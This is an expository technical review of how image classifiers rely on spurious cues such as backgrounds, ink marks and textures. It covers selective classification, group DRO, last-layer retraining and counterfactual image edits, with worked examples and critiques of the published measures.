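Many systems use selective classification, in which the classifier makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains and leaves the decision to a person. Jones and colleagues tested whether this makes the remaining predictions safer for minority groups. They trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and CelebA with the same settings as the ordinary networks above, then raised the threshold step by step. The classifier had no group labels, so every group had the same threshold.

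Their score is half the log-odds of the predicted label, and the margin is the score with its sign flipped if the prediction is wrong. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88.1%, and a score of 2 to 98.2%. With k labels instead of two, they add ½ × log(k − 1) so that the score is still zero when all labels are equally probable. The score always rises with the predicted label's probability, so any threshold on the score is equivalent to a threshold on the probability.

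At a threshold t, the classifier gives correct answers for the images with margins above t and wrong answers for those with margins below −t. It abstains on everything in between. Its accuracy on the images it answers is therefore

accuracy at t = share above t / (share above t + share below −t)

On both datasets, average accuracy rose with the confidence threshold, as intended. On CelebA, however, accuracy for blond men fell, meaning that the network was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. For waterbirds on land, accuracy rose at first and then fell. At the highest thresholds, so few predictions remain that the estimates are noisy.

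The same mixed pattern appeared in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this fluid with a drain, and networks can learn to look for the drain or other support devices. Networks tended to do worst on patients who had the fluid but no such device, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Jones and colleagues repeated the tests with a different measure of confidence. They switched off random units in the network ten times and recorded how much the probability of the predicted label varied, treating low variation as high confidence. The results were similar, but the fall on Waterbirds was more pronounced.

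Recalibrating the network with temperature scaling wouldn't help either, because it changes the size of the margins but not their order. With a threshold rescaled to match, the classifier answers the same images as before. For the same reason, we can't infer from the falling accuracy on CelebA how high the confidence was, only that the wrong answers about blond men tended to be more confident than the right ones.

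### Why a stricter threshold can lower accuracy

Jones and colleagues prove a theorem that explains much of this. Suppose that a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution, and that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean. This mild condition holds for the bell curve, the uniform distribution, and an even mixture of two equally wide bell curves. Then, as the threshold rises, the classifier's accuracy on the group never falls if it is right about at least half the group when it answers everything, and never rises if it is right about less than half.

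A higher threshold discards margins from zero outwards, on both sides at once. When the centre of the distribution is on the wrong side of zero, the correct answers are in the thinner tail, and they run out faster than the errors. The table applies this to bell curves that start at the worst-group accuracies of the ordinary networks above:

| Threshold, in standard deviations of the margin | Starting at 41.1%, as on CelebA | Starting at 60.0%, as on Waterbirds |
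|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.1% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 33.5% | 68.4% |
| 2 | 25.6% | 76.9% |

The CelebA result matches the theorem. The Waterbirds result doesn't follow the right-hand column, because the margins for waterbirds on land are asymmetric, with a longer tail on the side of confident errors (skewness −0.30). A second theorem shows that skew towards correct answers preserves a rising curve, and skew towards errors preserves a falling one. Neither theorem covers a group that is right more than half the time but skewed towards errors, a case Jones and colleagues leave open.

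The two-cue model fits the theorem. A misleading cue subtracts the same amount from the log-odds of every image in the group, which shifts the distribution towards errors without changing its shape. Once the centre passes zero, stricter thresholds lower the accuracy. In the chest X-rays, the worst group's margins look roughly like a shifted copy of the overall distribution. On Waterbirds they are also more spread out, so a constant subtraction doesn't fully describe the background's effect.

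### Comparing the groups fairly

Even when a stricter threshold helps the worst group, it may help the others much more. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with a group-agnostic reference that keeps as many right and wrong answers as the classifier does at every threshold, but picks them at random from all groups.

For example, suppose a classifier gets 920 of 1,000 images right, and a minority group of 100 images accounts for 50 of the right answers and 50 of the 80 wrong ones. A threshold keeps 460 right answers and 20 wrong ones, or half of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones. The reference would then keep an average of 25 right and 12.5 wrong answers from the minority group, and its accuracy there would rise from 50% to 67%. If the classifier instead kept 10 right and 15 wrong answers from that group, its accuracy there would fall to 40%, although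 its overall accuracy would be 95.8%, the same as the reference's.

On all five of their datasets, which also include two collections of text, the ordinary classifiers did substantially worse on the worst group than the reference. Jones and colleagues also prove that this is hard to avoid. A threshold just above zero discards the images whose probabilities are closest to 50%. If the classifier is right about more than half of the worst group, it can match the reference at every threshold only if

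density of the other groups' margins at zero / density of the worst group's margins at zero ≤ error rate of the other groups / error rate of the worst group

In Sagawa and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds, the error rate is 40% in the worst group and about 2.3% in the other three combined. The worst group's margins would therefore need to be about 18 times as dense around zero as those of the other groups, which means its predictions would need to have unusually low confidence. This condition rarely held when Jones and colleagues simulated mixtures of bell curves.

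### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in that average. Group DRO instead minimises the highest of the four groups' average losses. It requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images.

Group DRO does little for a network that can memorise its training set, because no group then has a high training loss to reduce. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy in the table above is 41.1% with or without group DRO. The strong penalty on large weights prevents memorising, so improving accuracy on one group can lower it on another. Ordinary training with the same penalty leads to poor accuracy on the minority groups, and worst-group accuracy is only 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA.

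The group labels don't have to be exact. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment but replaced the gender label with one for lipstick and four others, such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was still 78.9%.

Jones and colleagues then applied their thresholds to networks trained with group DRO. Accuracy in the worst group now rose with the threshold on both Waterbirds and CelebA, nearly as fast as in the group-agnostic reference, though a small gap remained on Waterbirds. Group DRO is designed only to make the loss similar across groups, but it also made the worst group's margins much more similar to those of the other groups. This is the clearest evidence from these datasets that training can change how confidence relates to accuracy in a minority group, not only the number of errors.

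### Retraining only the last layer

A network that misclassifies waterbirds on land might have failed to learn what waterbirds look like, or it might have learned this and let the background outweigh it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities. They measured accuracy in most of their tests, not confidence. (Their description of Waterbirds also attaches the group sizes to the wrong groups, giving 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water.)

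Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer, which turns features into logits. They trained the new layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They repeated this retraining ten times with different balanced sets and averaged the layer's weights.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
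|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, average | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, worst group | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, average | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The new layer could use only features the network already had, so those features must have contained enough information about the birds and the hair to classify most of the minority groups correctly. The original last layer had given that information too little weight relative to the cue.

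The original weights were not necessarily a mistake. In a balanced set, half the birds on land are landbirds, so the background is no longer evidence of the bird's type, and the prior is also zero. In the two-cue model, a waterbird on land would go from "landbird" at 75.0% to "waterbird" at 95.3%, with its object evidence unchanged at +3. A landbird on land would drop from 99.9% to 95.3%, because its background would no longer count in its favor. This is consistent with the fall in average accuracy, since the averages weight the groups as in training, where the background is a useful guide.

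Removing the background from the test images points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on four versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary test images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on their usual background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on their usual background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
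| 100% on their usual background | 38.4% | 94% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on grey almost as well as the other networks did. The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it can't have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was about the same as that of the network trained on the standard 95% mix. Some of the errors on minority groups may therefore come from scenery that a network has not learned to ignore, rather than from a learned correlation, which is the usual explanation.

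They also found that the logit for a complete Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the logits for the bird on grey and for its background without a bird. This supports the two-cue model's assumption that the two kinds of evidence add, at least for this dataset and network.

The network relied on whichever feature correlated with the label, and backgrounds had no special advantage over birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the spurious cue, worst-group accuracy was 77.4%. It rose to 93.1% when they removed the birds.

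### When are the object's features missing?

These networks had learned about birds from ImageNet before training on Waterbirds, which might explain why the features could be recovered. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which was the spurious cue. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of two other digits, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset.

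When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks had 0% accuracy on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy for the digits and the clothes. It worked for all three kinds of image when the top half matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images.

Some of that recovery could have come from general image features. As a control, the researchers trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves. This gave 61.4% accuracy on cars and trucks, not far above chance. The network trained on whole images whose two halves always matched did no better, so there is no sign that it had learned to tell cars from trucks. A network can therefore fail to learn object features when the cue is perfectly reliable and the object is much harder to recognise than the cue.

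Retraining the last layer was less effective against reliance on texture. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on photographs restyled as paintings, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Retraining the whole network raised it to 81%.

### Waterbirds results in 2026

The methods so far need at least some images that break the pattern. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (June 2026), Roder and Schweighofer tested what happens without such images. They measured the accuracy of ResNet-50s trained on all of Waterbirds and then on the majority groups alone.

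| Method | Worst group, all training images | Worst group, no minority images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |

Without minority images, last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training. The network may still have learned the bird's features, but the retraining data had no images in which the background did not match the bird.

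Roder and Schweighofer's own method creates the missing combinations. A person marks which patches of 287 training images contain the bird, and a small network learns from these to find the bird in the rest. Another network fills in the hole each bird leaves, and the program then pastes birds onto random backgrounds during training. Worst-group accuracy was above 92% with or without the minority images. Filling the holes with scrambled pixels instead often worked nearly as well.

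They also tested three large general-purpose models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP correctly classified 31.5% of the images in its worst group, and SAM 3, a model designed to outline objects, got 38.0%. Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a vision-language model released in 2025, reached 70.6% after the researchers instructed it to ignore the background. That was slightly below the ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

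These models weren't trained on data with the dataset's 95% correlation, so any effect of the background must come from associations in their own training data. But CLIP and SAM 3 classified only 60.0% and 64.1% of all test images correctly, which suggests that they had trouble with the categories themselves. "Waterbird" here means a particular list of seabirds and waterfowl, and a model may not apply the word to the same birds. Worst-group accuracy can't separate this mismatch from an effect of the background, because each group contains different birds.

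## Changing the cue within a single image

In Waterbirds and CelebA, each group contains different birds or different people, so a gap between two groups can come from anything that differs between their members. Comparing an image with an edited copy avoids this problem because the bird or face is the same in both. If the edit changes only the cue, the difference in the classifier's log-odds measures the effect of changing the cue.

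### Why pairs are better evidence than groups

Suppose the object evidence averages +4 for waterbirds on water but only +2 for waterbirds on land, because more of the birds on land are partly hidden. The average log-odds of the two groups would then differ by 2 even if the background had no effect. Between two images that differ only in background, the prior and the object evidence cancel, as they did for the cow moved from grass to sand.

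If the object and the cue interact, the difference still measures the edit's effect on that image, but the same edit may have a different effect on another object. This should matter less on Waterbirds, since Kirichenko and colleagues found that the contributions of bird and background to the logits are roughly additive.

The choice of method can change the conclusion. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) studied programs that classify faces by gender. Comparing groups of photographs suggested that performance depended on gender and skin colour. When they used synthetic faces matched on everything but one attribute, they found biases due to gender, hair length, age and facial hair. Skin colour may have looked important in the photographs because it was correlated with one of these attributes. *Benchmarking Algorithmic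 Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) makes the general point that comparing groups supports only correlational conclusions, while changing one attribute at a time supports causal ones. Both studies are mainly about accuracy, not confidence.

### One bird on several backgrounds

Sahoo and colleagues made four composites of each of the 5,794 Waterbirds test birds, 23,176 in all, and tested two CLIP models and SigLIP, a similar model, on them. None of the three had been trained on Waterbirds. In the main version of the test, each model compared the image with the names of 200 bird species. The researchers then combined the species logits into one for "waterbird" and one for "landbird", which is equivalent to adding the species' probabilities within each group. For the CLIP models, the difference between the two combined logits is therefore the log-odds of the predicted label.

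Swapping land for water, or water for land, changed this gap 1.39 to 1.67 times as much as swapping in another background of the same type, so same-type swaps produced 60% to 72% as much change. Without the same-type swap as a control, a researcher would have attributed the whole change to the difference between land and water. The change from same-type swaps may come partly from cutting and pasting and partly from real differences between scenes, since one forest can be much darker than another. The gap also has no sign, so it does not register a swap that flips the answer but leaves confidence the same.

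Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, also replace a Waterbirds background and keep the bird fixed, but they record how far the logit of the predicted label falls. Confidence stays the same if the other label's logit falls by the same amount, so a fall in the logit doesn't always mean a fall in confidence. They keep only pairs in which the fall exceeds a threshold, so we can't tell from their pairs how large the background's effect usually is.

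Their main experiment gives a reason to edit the image rather than the network's internal values. For each pair, they ran the original image through the network and, one layer at a time, replaced the values at the background's positions with those from the edited image. This reversed most of the background's effect in early layers but little of it in later ones, because information about the background had spread to other positions.

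### Ink on the skin

A researcher can also change the cue in front of the camera. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 skin lesions before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They then cropped the photographs to remove the ink. A network approved as a medical device in Europe gave each image a probability of melanoma. From the published rates, these are the numbers of lesions it flagged:

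| Images | Melanomas flagged, out of 23 | Benign moles flagged, out of 107 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the melanoma scores, and 41 more benign moles crossed the threshold. The counts don't show how far a typical score rose. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma scores higher than a randomly chosen benign mole, so it would not have changed if the ink had added the same amount to every lesion's log-odds. The AUC fell slightly, so the ink affected some lesions more than others, but the ranking changed little. The main harm came from benign moles crossing a fixed threshold.

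Winkler and colleagues suspect that ink was more common on melanomas in the training images, which would make it a spurious cue. Because they used real ink, the images have no digital artefacts, although two photographs of a mole can still differ slightly in angle or lighting. Cropping is a less clean comparison because it also removes surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the image. It reduced the false alarms to 3, well below the 17 without ink, so removing the ink can't account for the whole reduction.

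### Moving a face along a direction

Researchers can't photograph the same person at two ages on the same day, so they use generative models to edit faces. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on CelebA to detect smiles. Among people who weren't smiling, it wrongly predicted a smile for 19.0% of those with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. The two groups contain different people, so makeup may not be the cause of the difference.

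Their generator turns a list of 128 numbers, called a code, into a picture of a face. To find the direction for makeup, they collected codes for 800 faces with heavy makeup and 800 without, fitted a flat boundary between the two sets, and took the direction at right angles to it. Moving a code along this direction gradually adds makeup, and moving it the other way removes it. They did the same for other attributes, such as youth. Both images in a pair come from the generator, so any flaw it gives every face appears in both.

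Denton and colleagues recorded the average change in the smile score, a number between 0 and 1, and how often the answer flipped. The average score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit, and it changed more for faces whose original score was between 0.3 and 0.7. This doesn't necessarily mean that the network relied more on the attribute in those faces, since the same change in log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%.

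The direction for makeup often changed the hair too, and such edits sometimes added or removed a beard. The researchers inspected the faces and found that the mouth stayed much the same for many attributes, but they left a larger test with human observers to future work. They also chose not to edit CelebA's "male" label, partly because doing so would change a set of correlated features. The same problem affects any paired test of the hair-colour task, where gender is the cue, because an editor can't change "gender" and keep the rest of the face fixed.

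### Counterfactual Alignment

Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, change the image until the classifier's score falls, then check whether the cue has changed. This reverses the order of experiments that change the cue first and then observe the classifier.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a code and rebuilds it, keeps the edited images plausible. The method moves the code in the direction that lowers the classifier's score most steeply, until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. A second classifier, trained to recognise the cue, then scores the rebuilt image before and after the edit:

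relative change = change in the cue classifier's score / change in the original classifier's score

For example, if the score for "waterbird" falls by 0.60 and the score for "water background" falls by 0.21, the relative change is 0.35. A value of 0 means that the cue classifier's score didn't change, and a negative value means that it rose.

They compared three Waterbirds models. One was trained in the ordinary way, one with group DRO, and one with Just Train Twice, which trains a second time with extra weight on the images the first model got wrong. The table shows the AUC on images that break the usual pairing of bird and background.

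| Training | Relative change, water | Relative change, land | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.35 | −0.36 | 0.69 |
| Group DRO | 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.92 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.42 | −0.43 | 0.65 |

Group DRO reduced the overlap with the background classifiers and improved the ranking of the birds. Just Train Twice increased the overlap and worsened the ranking, so at least in this model, it made the reliance on backgrounds worse. The paper's summary nevertheless lists it among the methods in which Counterfactual Alignment detected a reduction in spurious correlations.

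On CelebA, lowering the ordinary model's score for blond hair slightly raised the score for "male", with a relative change of −0.052. Group DRO changed this to +0.025. Both values are tiny. At −0.052, a fall of 60 percentage points in "blond" raises "male" by about 3. But relative change uses probabilities, which can hide large effects when the cue classifier is very confident. Suppose an edit lowers "waterbird" from 80% to 20% and "water background" from 99.9% to 90%. The relative change is only 0.165, even though the log-odds fell more for "water background" (by 4.7) than for "waterbird" (by 2.8).

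Relative change also doesn't measure the cue's share of the decision. To check their method, Cohen and colleagues built a smile classifier with a known flaw by adding 0.3 times the score of an arched-eyebrow classifier to its output. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97, so the method had found the planted cue. But the eyebrows accounted for only 0.3 × 0.97, or 29%, of the fall in the combined score.

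The result also depends on the cue classifier. The researchers trained theirs on Waterbirds images. If those images had the usual correlation between bird and background, the water classifier may also respond to the bird, and some of the 0.25 that remained after group DRO could come from bird features that both classifiers use. Their autoencoder also had difficulty changing the features of birds, and the method can't detect a cue that the autoencoder can't alter.

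Applying the method to ordinary face classifiers showed that the correlation between a cue and a label is an unreliable guide to which features a classifier will use. "Male" and "big nose" often went together in the labels, but edits that changed one score had little effect on the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly related in the labels, yet edits to one strongly affected the other.

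### Editing a photograph by text prompt

Pasting and face generators work only for certain kinds of image. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits ordinary ImageNet photographs by changing their captions. One model writes a caption, a language model changes one element of the caption, such as the background or an adjective, and an image generator redraws the photograph to match. The researchers made 781 edited images from 15 classes that networks often recognise from context, such as "dog sled" and "howler monkey".

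As controls, they rebuilt the photographs without editing them, and edited them after replacing a random word in the caption. This is how accurate four models were:

| Model | Original | Rebuilt without an edit | Random word changed | Targeted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
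| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Rebuilding photographs with the generator had almost no effect, so that step alone doesn't explain the errors. For CLIP, however, random changes accounted for 6.1 of the 8.0 points lost under targeted edits.

Some of the remaining loss may come from edits that destroyed the object. In one case, changing "typewriter" to "stapler" also removed the space bar, which was the correct label. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible 95% of the time. If 5% of all the edited images no longer showed the labelled object, those images could account for up to 4 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 lost. The edited set also has more images of some classes than of others, so the two averages don't cover quite the same mix of classes.

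Prabhu and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the probability of the true label. On average, changing the background had the largest effect, followed by changing the medium, for instance from a photograph to a painting. ResNet-50 was the most sensitive model. In one photograph, it no longer recognised a dog sled after the huskies were replaced with schnauzers. Its probability for "dog sled" also dropped considerably when the huskies were replaced with other popular sled breeds.

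Their measure ignores the direction of the change. If half the edits raise the true label's probability by 10 points and the other half lower it by 10, the measure is 10 points, although the average change is zero. The measure also leaves out confidence in wrong answers, because it uses only the true label's probability.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports how the probability of a wrong label changes when its editing method adds a cue to a photograph but keeps the overall structure. The edit can make a classifier highly confident in the class that goes with the cue. For example, adding graffiti raises confidence in "freight car", and adding a jet of water raises confidence in "fireboat". This increase is expected, because the method chooses its edits partly by following the direction that increases confidence in that class. The evidence for a shortcut therefore comes from looking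 at the edited image. If a person sees only new graffiti and no freight car, graffiti was enough to raise the classifier's confidence.

### Separating the cue from the edit

The main objection to all these experiments is that the classifier may be responding to artefacts or unintended changes to the object caused by the edit. Each of the usual controls addresses only part of this objection. Human observers can confirm that a bird is still the same bird, but they may miss faint traces that affect a network. Rebuilding an image without an edit tests the generator, but a real edit redraws more of the picture. A same-type swap, such as replacing one land background with another, is a stronger control because it repeats the whole procedure without changing land to water.

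Swapping backgrounds in both directions also helps separate the effect of the background from the effect of pasting. Suppose that changing land to water adds 2 to the log-odds of "waterbird", and that pasting always subtracts 0.5 because it damages the bird's outline. Moving a waterbird from land to water then changes the log-odds by +1.5, and moving it back changes them by −2.5. Half the difference between these changes is 2, the effect of the background, and their average is −0.5, the effect of pasting. The calculation fails if pasting does more damage in one direction than the other, for instance because pale feathers are harder to cut out against water.

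### Fading the cue in steps

A single swap shows a classifier's output at only two levels of the cue. No published study appears to have gradually faded the background of Waterbirds images, or the gender cue in CelebA's hair-colour task, and plotted the classifier's probability at each step. Denton and colleagues' smile scores come closest for faces, but they are averages, and an average that changes steadily can hide sudden jumps at different steps for different faces. The experiments that faded the background texture of cue-conflict images recorded answers or similarities, not probabilities.

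For Waterbirds, a researcher could blend a land scene gradually into a water scene behind the same bird. The table shows what the two-cue model would predict with the values from the previous section, if cue evidence changes in proportion to the blend:

| Share of water in the blend | Waterbird: log-odds of "waterbird" | Waterbird: probability of "waterbird" | Landbird: log-odds of "waterbird" | Landbird: probability of "waterbird" |
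|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.1 | 25.0% | −7.1 | 0.1% |
| 25% | +0.35 | 58.7% | −5.65 | 0.4% |
| 50% | +1.8 | 85.8% | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| 75% | +3.25 | 96.3% | −2.75 | 6.0% |
| 100% | +4.7 | 99.1% | −1.3 | 21.4% |

For the waterbird, the first and last quarters of the blend each add 1.45 to the log-odds, but the first raises the probability by 34 points and the last by less than 3. A plot of probabilities alone would make the background seem to stop mattering once there is enough water.

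The distance between the two log-odds curves measures the effect of the bird, here 6 units at every step. If the curves stayed parallel in a real network, the background would shift the network's confidence without reducing its response to the bird. If they converged as the water became more visible, the network would be responding less to the bird. A sudden jump in both curves would suggest that the network recognises a type of scene rather than adding up evidence in proportion to the amount of water.

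A half-blended scene looks like a double exposure, which could affect the network's output for reasons unrelated to water. Blending one land scene into another would measure that effect at each step.

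## Confidence when the object is missing

A researcher can also remove the bird from the picture and record what the classifier predicts from the scene alone. Any remaining confidence can come from the cue or from something else in the image, such as a shadow, a trace of the bird, or the edge of the patch that covers it. Some can also come from the prior, which reflects how common each class was in training. Landbirds make up 76.8% of the Waterbirds training set, so a classifier might assign "landbird" a probability of 76.8% for a plain grey square. It can't assign any probability to "neither", because the softmax divides all of it among the listed labels.

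High confidence without the object shows that the cue can be enough for a prediction, but not that the cue would outweigh a visible object. In the two-cue model of Waterbirds, for example, water alone led to a prediction of "waterbird" with 85.2% confidence, but adding a landbird changed the prediction to "landbird" with 78.6% confidence.

### Photographs that contain only the cue

The most direct test uses unedited photographs that show the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a search for such photographs. The researchers split each ImageNet label's logit into a sum of components and inspected the most promising components of every label. They judged 322 components, from 230 labels, to be spurious. For example, one component of "hummingbird" responds mainly to red hummingbird feeders.

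They then sorted nine million photographs from another collection by the strength of a component. They kept those that did not show the labelled object but that four different networks all gave its label. For four cues, they print ten photographs each with a confidence, apparently from the ResNet-50 they used for the search:

| Cue in the photograph | Predicted label | Range of confidence | Average |
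|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeder | hummingbird | 78% to 94% | 87.5% |
| Graffiti | freight car | 79% to 97% | 86.0% |
| Eucalyptus or other plants | koala | 36% to 74% | 58.1% |
| Jet of water | fireboat | 53% to 84% | 71.1% |

For comparison, the researchers print five random training photographs of fireboats. The classifier's confidence was only 12% and 2% on two of these, lower than on any of the ten photographs of water jets without a fireboat.

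The selection rule required the four networks to assign the same label but not to be confident in it, so the rule alone doesn't explain average confidences of 58% to 87.5%. However, the researchers started with the photographs in which the component was strongest, then chose ten to print. The averages therefore show how confident the networks can be when given a photograph of a feeder, not how confident they usually are or how often they label such a photograph "hummingbird".

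The component values give a rough idea of how much of the confidence came from the cue. In one feeder photograph with 94% confidence, the feeder component was 5.7 units higher than in an average training photograph of a hummingbird. The log-odds of "hummingbird" against all other labels combined were log(0.94/0.06), or 2.75. Subtracting 5.7 gives −2.95, which would reduce the probability of "hummingbird" to 5%. In the graffiti photograph with 97% confidence, the component was 3.5 units above average. Subtracting 3.5 would still leave "freight car" at 49%, so something else in that picture must also have favoured that label.

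Two of the feeder photographs show bees on the feeder, and "bee" is one of ImageNet's labels. The network still classified both as "hummingbird", with at least 82% confidence. In these two cases the cue outweighed a visible object, although two hand-picked photographs of small insects are weak evidence about larger objects.

The researchers built a larger test set, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, and relaxed the rule so that only two of the four networks had to predict the label. They scored each network by AUC, which here is the chance that a photograph of the labelled object gets a higher probability for that label than a photograph with only the cue. The ResNet-50 from the search scored 0.630, perhaps partly because the researchers had used it to find the photographs. A newer network, ConvNeXt-L, scored 0.803 when trained only on the standard 1,000 labels and 0.910 when first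 trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has separate labels for some of the cues, such as bird feeders. Because AUC depends only on which photograph gets the higher probability, a network could score 1 while giving every feeder photograph a 90% probability of being a hummingbird, as long as every hummingbird photograph got more.

### Painting the object white

Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, covered the object with a white patch in 31,801 ImageNet photographs and tested 32 networks. They measured how often each network still named the missing object, which random guessing would do 0.1% of the time. ResNet-18 did so for 0.89% of the photographs, ResNet-101 for 1.55%, and the most accurate network, a large ResNeXt, for 5.88%.

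These rates are low compared with the 13.3% that six models averaged on the empty backgrounds of ImageNet-OOC1k. However, the two tests used different networks and photographs, and a white patch is unusual in a photograph, so the patch itself could push the networks toward certain labels. On the other hand, some correct answers may come from what remains of the object. For example, if a photograph shows several ants and the annotators marked only one, the others stay visible.

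As in the ImageNet-9 experiments, more accurate networks classified more images correctly from the background alone but lost less accuracy when the researchers replaced the background. So a larger network seems to get more information from both the object and the background, without necessarily giving the background more weight relative to the object.

Each network in the comparison above gave at least 94% of the photographs a label other than the missing object's, but the accuracy figures don't show how confident the networks were in those labels. Sehwag and colleagues print ResNet-18's confidence beside a few examples in which it still named the missing object, but they report no average.

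### Textures without objects

Texture can also be tested without an object, as with the patch of elephant skin that ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant" with 81.4% confidence. In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) gave ImageNet-trained networks 362,880 computer-generated pictures of 56 textures, such as "striped", "fluffy" and "cobwebbed". ResNet-50 labelled over 25,000 of them, about 7%, with confidence at or near 100% (the cutoff given in their introduction is 96%).

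They also point out that the confidence was often far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. With 1,000 labels, that level is very easy to exceed, so the 25,000 near-certain answers are the stronger result.

Some of these answers may not be mistakes. The strongest links between textures and labels included grids with "window screen" and a waffled pattern with "waffle iron". A window screen photographed from close up *is* a grid, so the texture may come close to defining the label rather than being a spurious cue. The link between paisley and "apron" is more clearly spurious, since an apron can have any pattern. Hoak and colleagues don't separate the 25,000 pictures into these two kinds.

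Their second experiment used the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set, in which the objects are present. They identified a texture in each photograph, grouped the photographs by predicted label, and found the most common texture in each group. Confidence was up to 40 percentage points higher when a photograph had the usual texture of its predicted label. How common a texture was among photographs with a given predicted label also correlated with the average confidence for those photographs, with coefficients from 0.56 to 0.67 across eight networks.

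### A texture detector that reads the classifier's output

The problem is that Hoak and colleagues identified textures from the classifier's output, not from the photograph itself. Their detector compares the classifier's softmax probabilities for the photograph with a profile of how the same classifier labels each texture, then picks the texture whose profile has the highest cosine similarity.

A toy example shows how this can create a link with confidence by itself. Suppose that the classifier calls every waffled texture "waffle iron", and that it divides grid textures equally between "window screen" and "shower curtain". It then labels two photographs "waffle iron":

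| | First photograph | Second photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "waffle iron" | 90% | 40% |
| Probability of "window screen" | 5% | 30% |
| Probability of "shower curtain" | 5% | 30% |
| Similarity to the waffled profile | 0.997 | 0.69 |
| Similarity to the grid profile | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Detected texture | waffled | grid |

With these profiles, the detector finds a waffled texture whenever the probability of "waffle iron" is above 41.4%, whatever the surface in the photograph looks like. Confidence would then be higher for photographs with the "usual" texture even if texture had no effect on the classifier. The rule is more complicated with 56 textures and 1,000 labels, but confidence still affects both sides of the comparison. Some of the 40 points and some of the correlation therefore come from the way texture is detected, and the published results don't show how much.

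Hoak and colleagues checked the detector against human judgments. Ten graduate students each saw 200 photographs and chose the best match for each from four textures, one from the detector and three selected at random. They agreed with the detector 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For several snakes, people chose "swirly" because of the coiled body, while the detector's label was "flecked", which fits the scales.

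The detector's answers are thus somewhat related to what people see, but the test is still circular. A classifier that recognises a dog by its shape will still give an output similar to the one it gives for fluffy textures, and people will also call the dog fluffy. A better test would take the textures from human answers, or from a separate program that uses only the photograph, and then compare the classifier's confidence.

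The same difficulty affects Hoak and colleagues' conclusion that misleading textures explain the confident errors on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that its creators selected because ImageNet-trained networks get them wrong, often with high confidence. In over 90% of them, the detected texture was not the usual one for the true label. In up to 60%, it was the usual texture for the wrong label the network predicted.

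When a network is confidently wrong, a detector that reads its output will nearly always find a texture that goes with the wrong label. Suppose a network calls a photograph of a lizard "honeycomb" with 99% confidence. The detector will choose the texture that most exclusively leads to "honeycomb", even if the lizard's outline caused the mistake. The set also contains only failures, so it can't show how often the same textures appear without causing an error. Not all the errors were confident, either. The network gave its answer only 12% confidence for the one photograph labelled "oystercatcher".

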